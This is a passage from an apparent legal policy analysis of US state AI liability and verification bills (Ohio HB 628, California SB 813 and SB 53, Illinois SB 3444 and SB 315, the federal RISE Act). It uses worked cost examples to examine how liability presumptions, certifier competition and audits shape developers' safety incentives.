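The other is that this conduct was a proximate cause of the injury, meaning a cause close enough for the law to hold the company responsible.

Ordinary carelessness is not on the list. Suppose a developer tells its verifier everything and follows every instruction, but carelessly overlooks a cheap safeguard that the verifier also misses. Someone injured as a result could prove negligence beyond doubt and still lose. Ohio's presumption is therefore much stronger than an ordinary presumption of reasonable care and, for a company that cooperates with its verifier, comes close to immunity from negligence claims.

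The presumption might not cover the hospital's $40 million loss, however. If the attack only cost the hospital income, that loss may count as neither personal injury nor property damage. The death of a patient because the intensive care unit lost its monitors would more clearly count as personal injury, so the presumption could be more useful against a claim by the patient's family than against one by the hospital.

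The House technology committee held three hearings in March 2026. The witness lists in the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* include Hadfield, Fathom and the Ohio Chamber of Commerce among the supporters and list no opponents. The record showed no further hearing or committee vote by September 2026. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the two-year session closes at the end of December 2026.

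Connecticut went further this spring by enacting a smaller scheme, a pilot programme under which its consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers. The Connecticut General Assembly (2026) says the pilot is meant to test whether third parties can ensure compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy.

### What a presumption does to a developer's choice

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to spend $10 million on a precaution, such as better monitoring for cyberattacks. The precaution would reduce the chance that somebody uses the model to cause $2 billion of harm, from 2% to 1%. The expected harm (the chance of the harm multiplied by its size) would then fall from $40 million to $20 million. That $20 million reduction is twice the cost of the precaution, so the developer ought to buy it.

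The developer, however, may look only at its own costs. Suppose courts never find it negligent if it takes the precaution, and find it negligent 60% of the time if it does not and the harm occurs. Leaving out the precaution then costs it $24 million in expected damages (2% × $2 billion × 60%), so it spends the $10 million on the precaution.

If the developer has a certificate and the resulting presumption reduces the 60% to 20%, its expected damages fall to $8 million, so it saves $2 million by leaving out the precaution. The people it might injure are $12 million worse off, even after counting the damages they could expect to win.

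A milder presumption might do no harm. The developer would skip the precaution only if its chance of losing in court fell below 25%, the point at which expected damages equal the precaution's $10 million cost. If the presumption reduced that chance from 60% to 30%, the developer would still take the precaution. Ohio's version could easily reduce it to below 25%, given how much the claimant would have to prove.

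The result also changes if the certifier requires the precaution. A developer that left it out would risk losing its certificate, and in Ohio an injured person could use the breach to rebut the presumption. Expected damages would return to about $24 million, so the developer would spend the $10 million on the precaution. In effect, the certifier's requirements replace the jury's opinion about what a careful developer would have done.

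### The case for letting the certifier decide

In the example so far, courts always recognise a careful developer. Ball doubts that they can, because judges and juries would have to settle technical questions on which leading experts disagree.

If juries understand so little about AI that they find the developer negligent 40% of the time, whatever it did, the $10 million precaution reduces the developer's expected damages by only $8 million, from $16 million to $8 million. Lawsuits alone then no longer give the developer a financial reason to take the precaution.

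A good certifier could fix this. Suppose it requires the precaution, and its certificate reduces the chance of losing in court to 10%. A certified developer would expect to pay $12 million: $10 million for the precaution and $2 million in damages. Without certification, it would skip the precaution and expect to pay $16 million, so it would join if the certifier charged less than $4 million. Specialists would choose developers' duties, and developers would know those duties in advance.

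This argument depends on courts being unreliable. If they always recognised careful developers, those developers would have little use for a certificate. It also depends on companies continuing to fear lawsuits. The Dispatch argues against private governance in general that companies will volunteer for oversight only if liability is unpleasant enough, so a legislature that made liability law fairer and more predictable would also make certification less attractive.

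Certification could also encourage developers to disclose risks they would otherwise hide. Ball argues that a developer that discovers an unlikely but severe risk, and finds it expensive to fix, may keep quiet so that it can later tell a court the harm was unforeseeable. Ohio's bill gives developers a good reason to tell their verifiers, because they can lose the presumption by failing to disclose a newly identified risk.

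### Doing the minimum

A certifier can require only the precautions it knows about. Suppose it requires the $10 million precaution and the developer takes it, which leaves a 1% chance of the $2 billion harm. The developer's engineers then think of another precaution that costs $5 million and would halve the remaining chance, preventing $10 million of expected harm.

Suppose an AI developer could make a safety improvement for between $4 million and $12 million, and would owe $20 million in damages if courts found it negligent for leaving the improvement out. If courts would find it negligent 60% of the time, its expected damages would be $12 million, so it would pay for the improvement. If a presumption in its favour reduced that figure to 20%, its expected damages would be $4 million, so it would not. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues more generally in *Don’t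 Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that ordinary liability encourages a developer to reduce risk by any method worth its cost, whereas a liability shield encourages it to do only what earns the shield.

Ohio's disclosure rule helps a little here, because a developer must report known shortcomings in its safeguards and the verifier could then order an improvement. But an engineer's idea for improving an adequate safeguard is not obviously a shortcoming, and a company that preferred to save $5 million would not report it as one.

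### Choosing the lenient certifier

Suppose certifier A requires the original $10 million precaution, certifier B does not, and both charge the same fee. The developer saves $2 million by choosing B. A then has to relax its standard or lose business, so competition between certifiers weakens the oversight it was supposed to improve.

Customers may not correct this. Weil observes that people who buy a household appliance want it to be safe because it might injure them, so its manufacturer has a reason to pay for a serious test. Much of the danger from frontier AI, however, falls on people who are not the developer's customers. The hospital in the earlier example was not a customer and had no say in the developer's choice of certifier.

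Every version of the idea therefore depends on the government to spot a lenient certifier. Weil thinks this defeats the purpose, because a government with enough expertise to second-guess the certifiers would have much less need of them. This slightly overstates the problem, since checking somebody else's test is usually easier than inventing one, and competitors have a reason to report a cheat. But officials must still be able to tell whether B left out the precaution because it was useless or because its clients disliked paying for it.

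The threat to revoke a certifier's licence is weaker in Ohio than it appears, because the presumption depends on whether a licensed verifier had verified the system at the time of the injury. If B's client causes a disaster and the attorney general revokes B's licence a month later, the client keeps its protection for that disaster. B's other clients lose protection only for future injuries, and they can then take the precaution for the same $10 million they would have spent under A, so choosing the lenient certifier has cost them very little.

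Revocation would be a better deterrent if it also removed protection for harm that had already happened. If the attorney general revoked B's licence after more than one disaster in eight, the developer's expected damages would then exceed $10 million, and it would take the precaution even though B did not require it.

Ohio could not simply add this rule to its bill. The bill requires the attorney general to revoke a verifier's licence whenever a verified system causes a material harm of the type the verifier was meant to prevent, unless the public interest requires a chance to correct the problem. If revocation applied retroactively, companies would tend to lose the presumption in the cases where they needed it. A retroactive rule would have to apply only when the verifier was at fault, which is closer to Ball's standard for revoking a licence.

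Automatic revocation can also penalise a verifier for bad luck. If a strict verifier has 50 clients, each with an independent 1% chance of causing a serious harm, the chance that at least one does so is about 40%. If a lenient verifier's 50 clients each have a 2% chance, it is about 64%. Strictness lowers the risk of revocation, but a good verifier could still easily lose its licence, and it might protect itself by turning away the developers whose models most need checking.

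### When the harm is larger than the developer

The example so far assumes that the developer can pay $2 billion. Suppose it has only $500 million. Without the original precaution or the presumption, its expected damages are 2% × $500 million × 60%, or $6 million, so it will not spend $10 million to avoid them. In this example, the same is true of any developer with less than about $833 million.

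The presumption doesn't weaken this developer's incentives any further, because the threat of a lawsuit had already failed to make it take the precaution. Voluntary certification wouldn't change that. If a certifier required the precaution, the developer would have to spend $10 million to avoid at most $6 million in damages, so it would not seek certification. Hadfield and Clark's version avoids this problem by making certification compulsory.

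Weil would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer covering the full $2 billion would charge about $24 million more if the developer left out the precaution, so the developer would take it. Insurers could hire the same specialists as a certifier and would lose their own money if they misjudged the risk. Weil's proposal includes no protection from lawsuits. Adding a presumption would reduce the insurer's expected payout from $24 million to $8 million, the premium would fall with it, and the precaution would again cost more than it saved.

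No group of insurers could pay for an AI catastrophe on the scale of COVID-19, which cost the United States $16 trillion according to an estimate Weil cites. Like the developer with $500 million, an insurer could lose no more than it had. Weil proposes making all frontier developers share the cost of very large harms and keeping public oversight of the risks that premiums do not reflect.

An essay in Lawfare takes a similar view of lawsuits in general, arguing that they can push frontier developers towards safer practices but that regulation would probably be better if a country could have only one. For the largest harms, the government would have to require precautions directly, or require developers to use a certifier that requires them.

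## California's SB 813, from immunity to evidence

Ohio's bill would make it very hard for an injured person to win against a verified company. California's SB 813, as proposed in March 2025, would have given companies even more protection, but almost none of it was left when the bill became law in September 2026. Under the law, a company can tell a court that it passed an audit, but the court can still find against it.

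As introduced in February 2025, SB 813 would have required occupational therapists to keep patients' records for ten years instead of seven. A month later its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the whole text with a scheme for certifying AI systems. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) collects the later versions, and the table lists the main ones.

| Version | Who writes the standard | Who approves the verifiers | Effect in a lawsuit |
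|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Private certifiers | Attorney general | Affirmative defence, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Private certifiers | Attorney general | Rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
| January 2026 | Private verifiers | State commission | None stated |
| July 2026 | State commission | State agency | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |
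| Signed in September 2026 | Nobody in particular; verifiers propose their own methods | State agency | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

### How the protection disappeared

The March 2025 defence protected anyone sued over a certified system, including a company that had only bought it. The only condition was that the system was certified when the injury happened. Three advocacy groups opposed to the bill gave the example of an armed AI drone that shoots down an airliner by mistake. They pointed out that its developer would escape liability even if the certifier had begun to withdraw the certificate and the attorney general had begun to remove the certifier.

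At the hearing on 29 April, McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a presumption of due care, and the 1 May text made the change. The presumption covered only claims against developers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee gave the example of a pedestrian killed by a self-driving car that a company had put on the road despite known safety problems. Under the new text, the pedestrian's family could sue that company in the ordinary way. They would face the presumption only if they sued the software's developer, and they could rebut it with evidence.

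A presumption this weak adds little in a negligence case, so the bill lost most of the legal protection it offered in spring 2025, even though it still contained a presumption.

The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) warned that the presumption might encourage people to bring claims they would otherwise have dropped, at a cost of about $10,500 for each day in court. This prediction is odd because the rule favoured defendants. The committee's other concern, that cases would become more complex, was more plausible because judges would have had to decide whether the evidence contradicted the presumption. The committee held the bill on 23 May, and it made no further progress that year.

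McNerney deleted the presumption in his amendments of 5 January 2026, though this is easy to miss in the official record. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), completed later that month, lists no presumption among the bill's provisions, but its section on costs still describes one because it repeats the Appropriations Committee's estimate from May 2025. The analysis for the Senate's final vote in August repeats the passage.

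The January version kept much of the rest of the scheme. It renamed the certifiers IVOs, the term Ohio's bill uses, and had a new state commission designate them. Each applicant would propose its own definition of acceptable risk, with measurements and targets. The commission could reject a bad plan but not modify it.

TechNet, a technology trade group, complained that the new version "lacks clear incentives". Developers did have less reason to volunteer without the defence, but TechNet had also opposed the version that included it. The Senate passed the bill 31 to 7.

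### The plan for state standards

In June 2026 McNerney changed the bill again, so that the state would write the standards itself. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a seven-member commission that would have published two kinds of standard. A minimum compliance standard would help auditors check whether an AI system met existing California law. An advanced safety standard would identify systems that substantially exceeded legal requirements, followed emerging best practice and achieved demonstrable results. IVOs would specialise in the advanced standards.

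Outside experts could submit advanced standards for the commission to evaluate. This resembled the European arrangement for harmonised standards.

The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that seven people could judge standards for medicine, finance, transport and all the other fields that use AI. It also asked whether the standards would be advice, unofficial benchmarks or conditions for complying with other laws, and whether the commission would have to invite public comment before adopting them. Fifty years earlier, Arthur Andersen had raised a similar objection to the SEC's use of accounting standards. The committee's analysis suggested that working groups could draft the standards and that California's formal rulemaking procedure could govern their adoption.

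At the committee's hearing on 1 July, McNerney agreed to add a clause about lawsuits claiming that an AI system had caused harm. In those cases, the fact that an auditor had examined the system under one of the published standards would be "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The June text had contained only a rule that failing to meet a standard would not by itself make a company liable.

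The Assembly Appropriations Committee then estimated that the commission would probably cost tens of millions of dollars. On 24 August McNerney dropped the commission and both kinds of standard, perhaps partly because of the cost. He kept the clause about lawsuits, although the standards it referred to were no longer in the bill.

### What the signed law requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The scheme does not require any developer to hire an IVO or undergo an audit.

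Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how organisations apply to become IVOs, what criteria they must meet and how it will suspend or remove them. An applicant must describe its qualifications and the benchmarks, measurements and methods it intends to use. The agency must consider at least whether the applicant:

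- can assess the risks of an AI system and identify suitable ways to measure them
- has staff with enough technical expertise
- manages its conflicts of interest
- is independent of the companies it assesses.

The agency can also suspend or remove an IVO after considering problems such as misleading audit reports, poor records or lapses in cybersecurity.

The law doesn't define an acceptable level of risk, and it no longer asks applicants to propose one. Designation is therefore a judgment about the verifier's competence, and two competent verifiers could disagree about whether a model is safe enough to release. The agency must state on its website that publishing its criteria is not an endorsement of any AI system.

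Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report that summarises its standards and methods and describes relevant changes to its governance or funding. The IVO does not have to report the results of its model assessments. The January version would have required aggregated results, along with the corrections the IVO had ordered and whether companies had made them. Officials would have learned more from those reports about whether an IVO passed nearly everybody.

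### Whether the clause about lawsuits adds anything

The clause probably adds very little in a negligence case, because California juries can already consider this kind of evidence. It would be harder for a lawyer to argue that an audit is irrelevant, but few judges would have accepted that argument anyway.

SB 813's clause might matter more in a design-defect case, where a manufacturer generally cannot rely on industry custom. The clause applies to any lawsuit alleging that the development, modification or use of an AI system caused harm, so a developer could argue that the jury must hear about its audit even in a design-defect case. The claimant could answer that an audit may be relevant to a lawsuit without being relevant to every issue in it. The clause does not specify what the audit is supposed to prove, so a court will have to settle this.

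There is also some doubt about which standards count. In July the clause referred to standards "published" under the bill, which meant the commission's, but the final law refers to standards "identified" under it. When the agency writes its criteria for IVOs, it must identify and consider existing standards, including frameworks published by AI developers. A developer might therefore argue that its own safety framework became an identified standard once the agency had considered it. The legislature probably did not intend this, but no definition in the law rules it out.

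The clause does not depend on the audit's result either, since it makes relevant "the fact that an audit has been performed". If a developer ignored serious failings found by an auditor, the claimant would want to cite the audit as much as a developer would want to cite a favourable one. A developer that expects a bad result could avoid creating this evidence by not hiring an auditor.

It is also unclear whether the clause covers the most useful kind of assessment. The law defines a covered AI audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Anthropic, which supported the bill, contrasted such audits with the work of IVOs, which would test the models themselves.

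Suppose an attacker shuts down a hospital with help from an AI model, and the hospital sues the model's developer. An auditor had confirmed that the developer employed people to review suspicious requests and kept proper records. An IVO had separately spent a month trying to make the model write working attack code, and had succeeded in 3 of 200 attempts. The jury would learn more about the danger from the IVO's findings than from the auditor's, but a lawyer could argue that the IVO's findings did not come from an "audit". The judge could still admit them under the ordinary rules of evidence, so losing this argument would do almost no harm to either side's case.

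### The arguments that changed the bill

The Senate Judiciary Committee objected to the original defence mainly because it left a company that used certified software better off not investigating the software's dangers. If the company never looked, nobody could show that it had meant to cause harm. The committee also worried about certified chatbots that encourage suicide, because the victims' families would lose claims that another California bill was about to give them.

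The March text's opening declarations contained the supporters' reply that lower litigation risk would encourage investment and that companies would have to take "heightened care" to earn a certificate. This assumes that the certifier hears about problems. In the self-driving car example, the company running the cars noticed the danger, but the bill required certifiers to plan only for disclosures from developers. Limiting the protection to developers was a better answer, and requiring disclosures from companies that use AI, as the January 2026 version did, would have helped too.

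The final law is close to what the Consumer Attorneys of California wanted, which was for courts to keep deciding whether compliance with a private standard was enough. The group was still on the Senate's list of opponents in January 2026 but not on the Assembly committee's list in July. This compromise gives developers less predictability.

Business groups objected to nearly every version. In 2025 the Chamber of Commerce thought the attorney general's office lacked the technical expertise to approve certifiers and complained that the bill kept industry out of those certifiers. TechNet wanted California to use established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. In 2026 TechNet warned that Ohio, Connecticut and California might each define best practice differently, leaving companies to satisfy conflicting rules.

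The final law addresses much of this. The agency must, where practicable, align its criteria with existing professional standards and let companies reuse reports they prepared for similar requirements. Its working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts.

The Business Software Alliance, another trade group, remained opposed. It thought a state scheme was premature and that the clause about lawsuits might lead courts to expect voluntary audits. If four frontier developers buy audits and a fifth does not, someone injured by the fifth developer's model will ask why. SB 813 prevents liability based *solely* on failure to meet a standard, but the claimant can still ask that question. They could also ask it without SB 813, just as the barge owners asked why the tugs had no radios.

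The complaint that the scheme is premature can also be an argument for it. In a letter opposing the companion bill, AB 1405, four business groups called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent" and listed what it lacked, including common procedures and rules of professional conduct. The Assembly privacy committee took this as a reason to decide who may conduct audits and how auditors should stay independent. The committee's reasoning seems right, although official approval could give weak tests more credibility than they deserve.

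A group of academics and civil society experts who supported SB 813 wrote in 2025 that traditional agencies would struggle to regulate a technology whose future abilities nobody could predict, and that independent experts could revise their standards faster. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, made a similar case and added that verified companies would gain an advantage over their competitors. It cited the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) as a successful model.

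The comparison is weak because the SEC's presumption backs FASB's standards. A developer that ignores every IVO in California faces no such presumption and has nothing to file with the agency. Without a legal reward, the scheme depends on customers preferring verified products.

Some supporters appear to want SB 813 mainly as preparation for a stricter law. Anthropic called it a "simple but important step" and said more work was needed to ensure that outside experts evaluate developers' safeguards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in June for compulsory testing of the most powerful models and for the power to block their release. CIO Dive reported that OpenAI would have preferred a federal requirement but described California's laws as a step in the right direction. SB 813 gives developers little reason to volunteer, but that matters less if compulsory testing is coming.

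By the final votes on 30 August, the Senate's analysis listed only the Business Software Alliance in opposition, down from nine groups in January. Amendments had removed the legal protection, which was the consumer groups' main complaint, and the commission, which accounted for much of what the Chamber disliked. The Assembly passed the bill 67–6 and the Senate 37–0.

### How independent the verifiers would be

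Fathom sponsored the bill and hoped to become a certifier under it. It told the Senate Judiciary Committee that it was one of probably only a handful of organisations with the necessary expertise. The March 2025 version required the attorney general to designate at least one certifier, and the coalition that devised the drone example doubted that anyone except Fathom could qualify. Fathom may well have been competent, but it was asking the legislature to create a valuable legal protection that it could then help to sell.

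That version told the attorney general to consider an applicant's independence from the AI industry but set no threshold. Each certifier would audit its own board, funding and civil society representation every year, and this was the main check on its independence. Amendments in May 2025 added conflict-of-interest rules from the attorney general, including disclosure of donors and certification income, but kept the self-audit.

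The January 2026 version of the bill would have barred commissioners from working for AI companies, owning shares in them except through funds, or taking a job with an IVO for a year after leaving. It was less strict about the verifiers, which would still have audited themselves. The June version reversed the approach to commissioners by reserving two of the commission's seven seats for businesses that develop or use AI. This answered the complaint that industry had no voice, but it would have given companies a say in the standards auditors used to judge them.

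The 24 August text required an IVO to have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company it assessed. A strict reading could have disqualified a verifier that relied on its clients' fees. Two days later, McNerney removed "financial". The final law lets a company pay its IVO at reasonable market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result.

Suppose an IVO earns $5 million a year, including $2 million from one developer. The law forbids the developer to offer a $500,000 bonus for a favourable assessment, but the developer can still hire a different IVO the year after an unfavourable one. The IVO therefore knows that an unfavourable assessment could lose it $2 million a year. The Assembly's floor analysis described the final version as requiring IVOs to be "financially independent", which overstates their independence. A framework that Anthropic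 published in June 2026 suggested government or pooled funding so that no evaluator would rely on a single developer, but SB 813 provides neither.

### The companion registry

Newsom signed AB 1405 the same day. The bill, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. An earlier version of SB 813 would have taken effect only if AB 1405 also became law, but McNerney dropped that condition.

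AB 1405's registry helps a company find an auditor who meets the state's professional standards, while SB 813 lets the state recognise auditors with particular expertise in AI risk. An IVO can gain this recognition without auditing compliance with state law, so an organisation that only tests models for dangerous capabilities can apply.

An earlier version of AB 1405, from 2025, would have enrolled auditors to carry out audits required by law and let people report auditors' misconduct. When the Assembly considered SB 813 in August 2026, California had not enacted any requirement for an independent AI audit, although legislators had repeatedly proposed one. An early draft of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier developers, would have made large developers hire an auditor every year to check whether they followed their own safety protocols. The legislature removed that duty before passing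 the law.

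## Protection for developers that follow their own published rules

SB 3444, an Illinois bill filed in February 2026, would have made frontier developers immune from lawsuits over certain disasters if they published their own safety rules and followed them until they released the model. It did not require any outside assessment. The bill offered far more protection than California's SB 813, under which passing an outside assessment helps a developer very little in court.

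### What SB 3444 offered

Under SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, the immunity covered only "critical harms". A critical harm was one that a frontier model caused or materially enabled, and that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion of damage to property. This could happen through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through the model acting without meaningful human intervention and doing something that would be a crime if a person did it.

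The hospital that lost $40 million in a cyberattack could still have sued, because its loss was too small to trigger the protection and a human attacker was using the model. But if a terrorist group uses a model to make a nerve agent, victims and their families can sue the developer for negligence only if the attack kills or seriously injures fewer than 100 people.

A supporter could answer that one such disaster might bankrupt a developer. Congress had a similar worry about nuclear power in 1957, and the Price-Anderson Act capped operators' liability. But that act also arranged insurance and public money for victims, and SB 3444 provided neither.

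To qualify, a developer had to publish a "safety and security protocol", which is much the same as a safety framework. It also had to publish a summary of the model's test results when it released the model. The protocol had to outline how the developer tested for critical harms, reduced the risks and protected unreleased models from theft, and what thresholds it used. The developer chose the thresholds itself. For each one, it had to describe only the "potential actions" it "may take", so it did not have to commit to any of them. No official or auditor would check whether the developer had followed the protocol.

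A developer could skip publication for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference from one it had already evaluated. A developer with a broadly similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements of the EU's code of practice, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing. Under the bill's wording, agreeing to the EU requirements was enough, and a developer that later breached them would not clearly lose its immunity.

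The immunity did not cover a developer that caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness roughly means ignoring a known serious risk, so a developer that was merely careless would have kept its immunity. Suppose the developer's protocol promised round-the-clock monitoring for requests about nerve agents. After the release, a scheduling mistake left several night shifts unstaffed, and terrorists who used the model on those nights killed 300 people. The victims' families could lose their case even if they proved negligence. They could not rely on the broken promise either, because the developer only had to adhere to its protocol "prior to the release of the frontier model".

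### OpenAI's support and the bill's failure

According to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, SB 3444's sponsor described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI", and the company testified for it. In April, an OpenAI spokesperson told Wired that the company liked the bill's approach because it reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*).

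Anthropic opposed SB 3444 and called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Gabriel Weil, who also criticises Ohio-style certification, objected that the bill would give developers nearly total protection from liability for extreme events in exchange for a very weak requirement. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that fault typically does not matter when a company does something highly dangerous. Courts apply that rule to blasting with explosives, for example, but have not settled whether it covers frontier AI. Her conclusion that the bill set a very low bar does not depend on that question, because the bill protected developers even from ordinary negligence claims.

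In May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that the company did not support the safe harbour. She said OpenAI had backed SB 3444 because it helped align state rules with emerging national standards, and that some people had mistaken the company's silence on liability for an endorsement. Her explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill's text, which made publishing a protocol a condition of the immunity and not a separate duty. Without the immunity, SB 3444 would have required almost nothing of a developer.

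The bill never reached a vote. The Senate sent it back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). A day earlier, the Senate had passed a much stricter bill, SB 315, by 52 votes to 5. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the House then passed it by 110 votes to none. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315.

### The RISE Act

In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming proposed a narrower protection in Congress, the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act. The bill covered AI products that professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers use to serve their clients. Developers would be immune from civil liability for a product's errors if they met certain disclosure conditions.

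To qualify for the immunity, a developer would have to publish a model card, which describes a model's training, performance and limits, and a model specification, which contains the instructions that shape the model's intended behaviour. It could redact trade secrets only if they were unrelated to safety. It would also have to tell professionals about known weaknesses, and update its documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new kind of failure. The immunity would not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct or fraud.

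If a doctor relies on an AI tool that misses a tumour on a scan, the patient could sue the doctor but not the developer. This makes some sense, because a doctor who knows that the tool often misses small tumours can look for them herself. But the victims of a nerve agent attack could have done nothing with the information that SB 3444 required a developer to publish.

American drug law uses a similar idea. A manufacturer can usually meet its duty to warn patients by warning the doctors who prescribe the drug, though it may still be liable if it made the drug badly. The RISE Act, which Congress has not passed, would have gone further and protected a developer that honestly disclosed a fault it could have fixed cheaply.

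### California's duty to follow the framework

California's SB 53 makes a developer's own rules binding but gives the developer no immunity for following them. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework".

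The developer still chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. It must describe how it uses outside assessors, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the developer does not have to undergo an audit. If it breaks its own rules, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue, so bad publicity may be the greater deterrent.

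SB 53 does not protect developers from injury claims. Its duties add to those under other laws, and it does not change existing rights and remedies. In a negligence case, the fact that a developer followed its published framework is therefore only evidence of care.

A developer that broke its framework might face greater liability. Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, the state's version of negligence per se, breaking a statute meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred can raise a presumption of negligence. SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its framework, so a claimant could argue that a developer that broke its own rules also broke the statute. The *Restatement* urges caution about using a company's safety manual against it, but this argument would give the manual nearly the force of law.

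The hospital might struggle to use the argument because SB 53's frameworks address catastrophic risks, those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The developer would reply that the legislature was not thinking of a $40 million loss. Families of people killed in a nerve agent attack would have a much better case. No court appears to have decided whether section 669 applies to a framework.

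### Illinois adds an annual audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law applies to the same size of developer as SB 53 and imposes a similar duty to follow a published framework. It also requires independent audits, which neither California nor New York does, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The original version of New York's RAISE Act required audits, but lawmakers removed the requirement because of industry opposition, Transformer reports.

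Under SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the duty to comply with a framework and the duty to hire an auditor every year both begin on 1 January 2028. The auditor may see unredacted documents, though the developer can insist that it reads them on the premises and takes no copies. It must report:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's requirements for frameworks and disclosure
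- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement
- how well the developer's internal controls work, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out the framework.

The developer has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that the state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the report.

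SB 315 does not give developers immunity for a good audit. According to LegiScan, it provides for civil penalties but does not let injured people sue under the act itself. In an ordinary negligence case, a favourable audit report would probably persuade a jury more than the developer's own claim that it had followed its rules. An unfavourable report would give the claimant a list of the developer's deviations from those rules, signed by an expert the developer had hired.

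The act also lets a developer comply by meeting federal requirements instead. State officials must first designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document, which must require audits at least substantially equivalent to the Illinois audits. SB 3444 would have accepted an agreement with a federal agency even if the agreement involved no audit of the developer's conduct.

### Auditing without settled standards

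Auditors under SB 315 must work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are a particular set of rules, covering matters such as how to plan an audit and how much evidence to collect. An auditor who follows them can check a company's accounts against the standards of the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB). In a frontier AI audit, the developer sets its own requirements, and no recognised body has yet written generally accepted rules on how an outsider should check compliance.

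NetChoice, a technology trade group, objected that the bill required audits without a defined methodology, standards for what they should assess or a system for certifying auditors. It also objected that the bill included no process or timeline for developing them. A developer could therefore hire a competent auditor in good faith and later learn that the attorney general considered the auditor's methods inadequate.

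The problem is smaller if the auditor only has to check whether the developer kept its promises. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the task this way. Suppose a framework requires two named executives to approve the release of any model that completes more than 20% of a set of cyberattack tasks, and a new model completes 26%. An auditor could compare the test record, the two signatures and the release date without knowing much about cyberattacks.

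If a developer's framework promises "appropriate safeguards" for models with "significant" capabilities, an auditor has nothing definite to compare the developer's conduct with. Accountants' professional standards for checking things other than financial statements already require objective, measurable criteria. A careful firm might refuse to audit such a framework, but a less careful one might certify that the developer had substantially complied with promises so vague that it could hardly have broken them.

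Even a perfect audit of the first framework would not show that 20% was a sensible limit, or that the tasks resembled real attacks, which depends on how reliable AI evaluations are. SB 315 pushes developers slightly towards outside standards by requiring a framework to describe how the developer approaches incorporating national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If a developer commits to such a standard in its framework, it must comply with it. A private standard could acquire legal force this way, although the developer could later remove it from the framework.

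### When the protected company writes the standard

Under SB 53 and SB 315, the attorney general can penalise a developer for breaking any definite promise, which gives developers another reason to promise little. Under SB 3444, a developer could have lost its immunity from injury claims by breaking any promise about its conduct before release. But even developers that made weak promises could have received that immunity, which the two enacted laws do not offer.

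In the Ohio example, an uncertified developer spent $10 million on a precaution to avoid $24 million in expected damages. Under SB 3444, if the harm counted as a critical harm, the developer could have left the precaution out of its protocol, saved the $10 million and owed nothing unless a court found it reckless. Ohio's private verifier could at least have insisted on the precaution. Under SB 53, the developer could also leave the precaution out of its framework, but it would still face the expected damages, so it would have a reason to take the precaution anyway.

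SB 53 and SB 315 also let a developer change its rules, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. A developer might relax a rule on 1 March, release a model on 10 March and publish the relaxed rule on 31 March. The attorney general could argue that the earlier version remained binding until 31 March, but the wording of SB 315 does not settle the point.

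Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment in February 2026, and the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). If a law had granted immunity to developers that followed their published policies, Anthropic could have qualified both before and after the change, even though the two versions required different things in the same circumstances.

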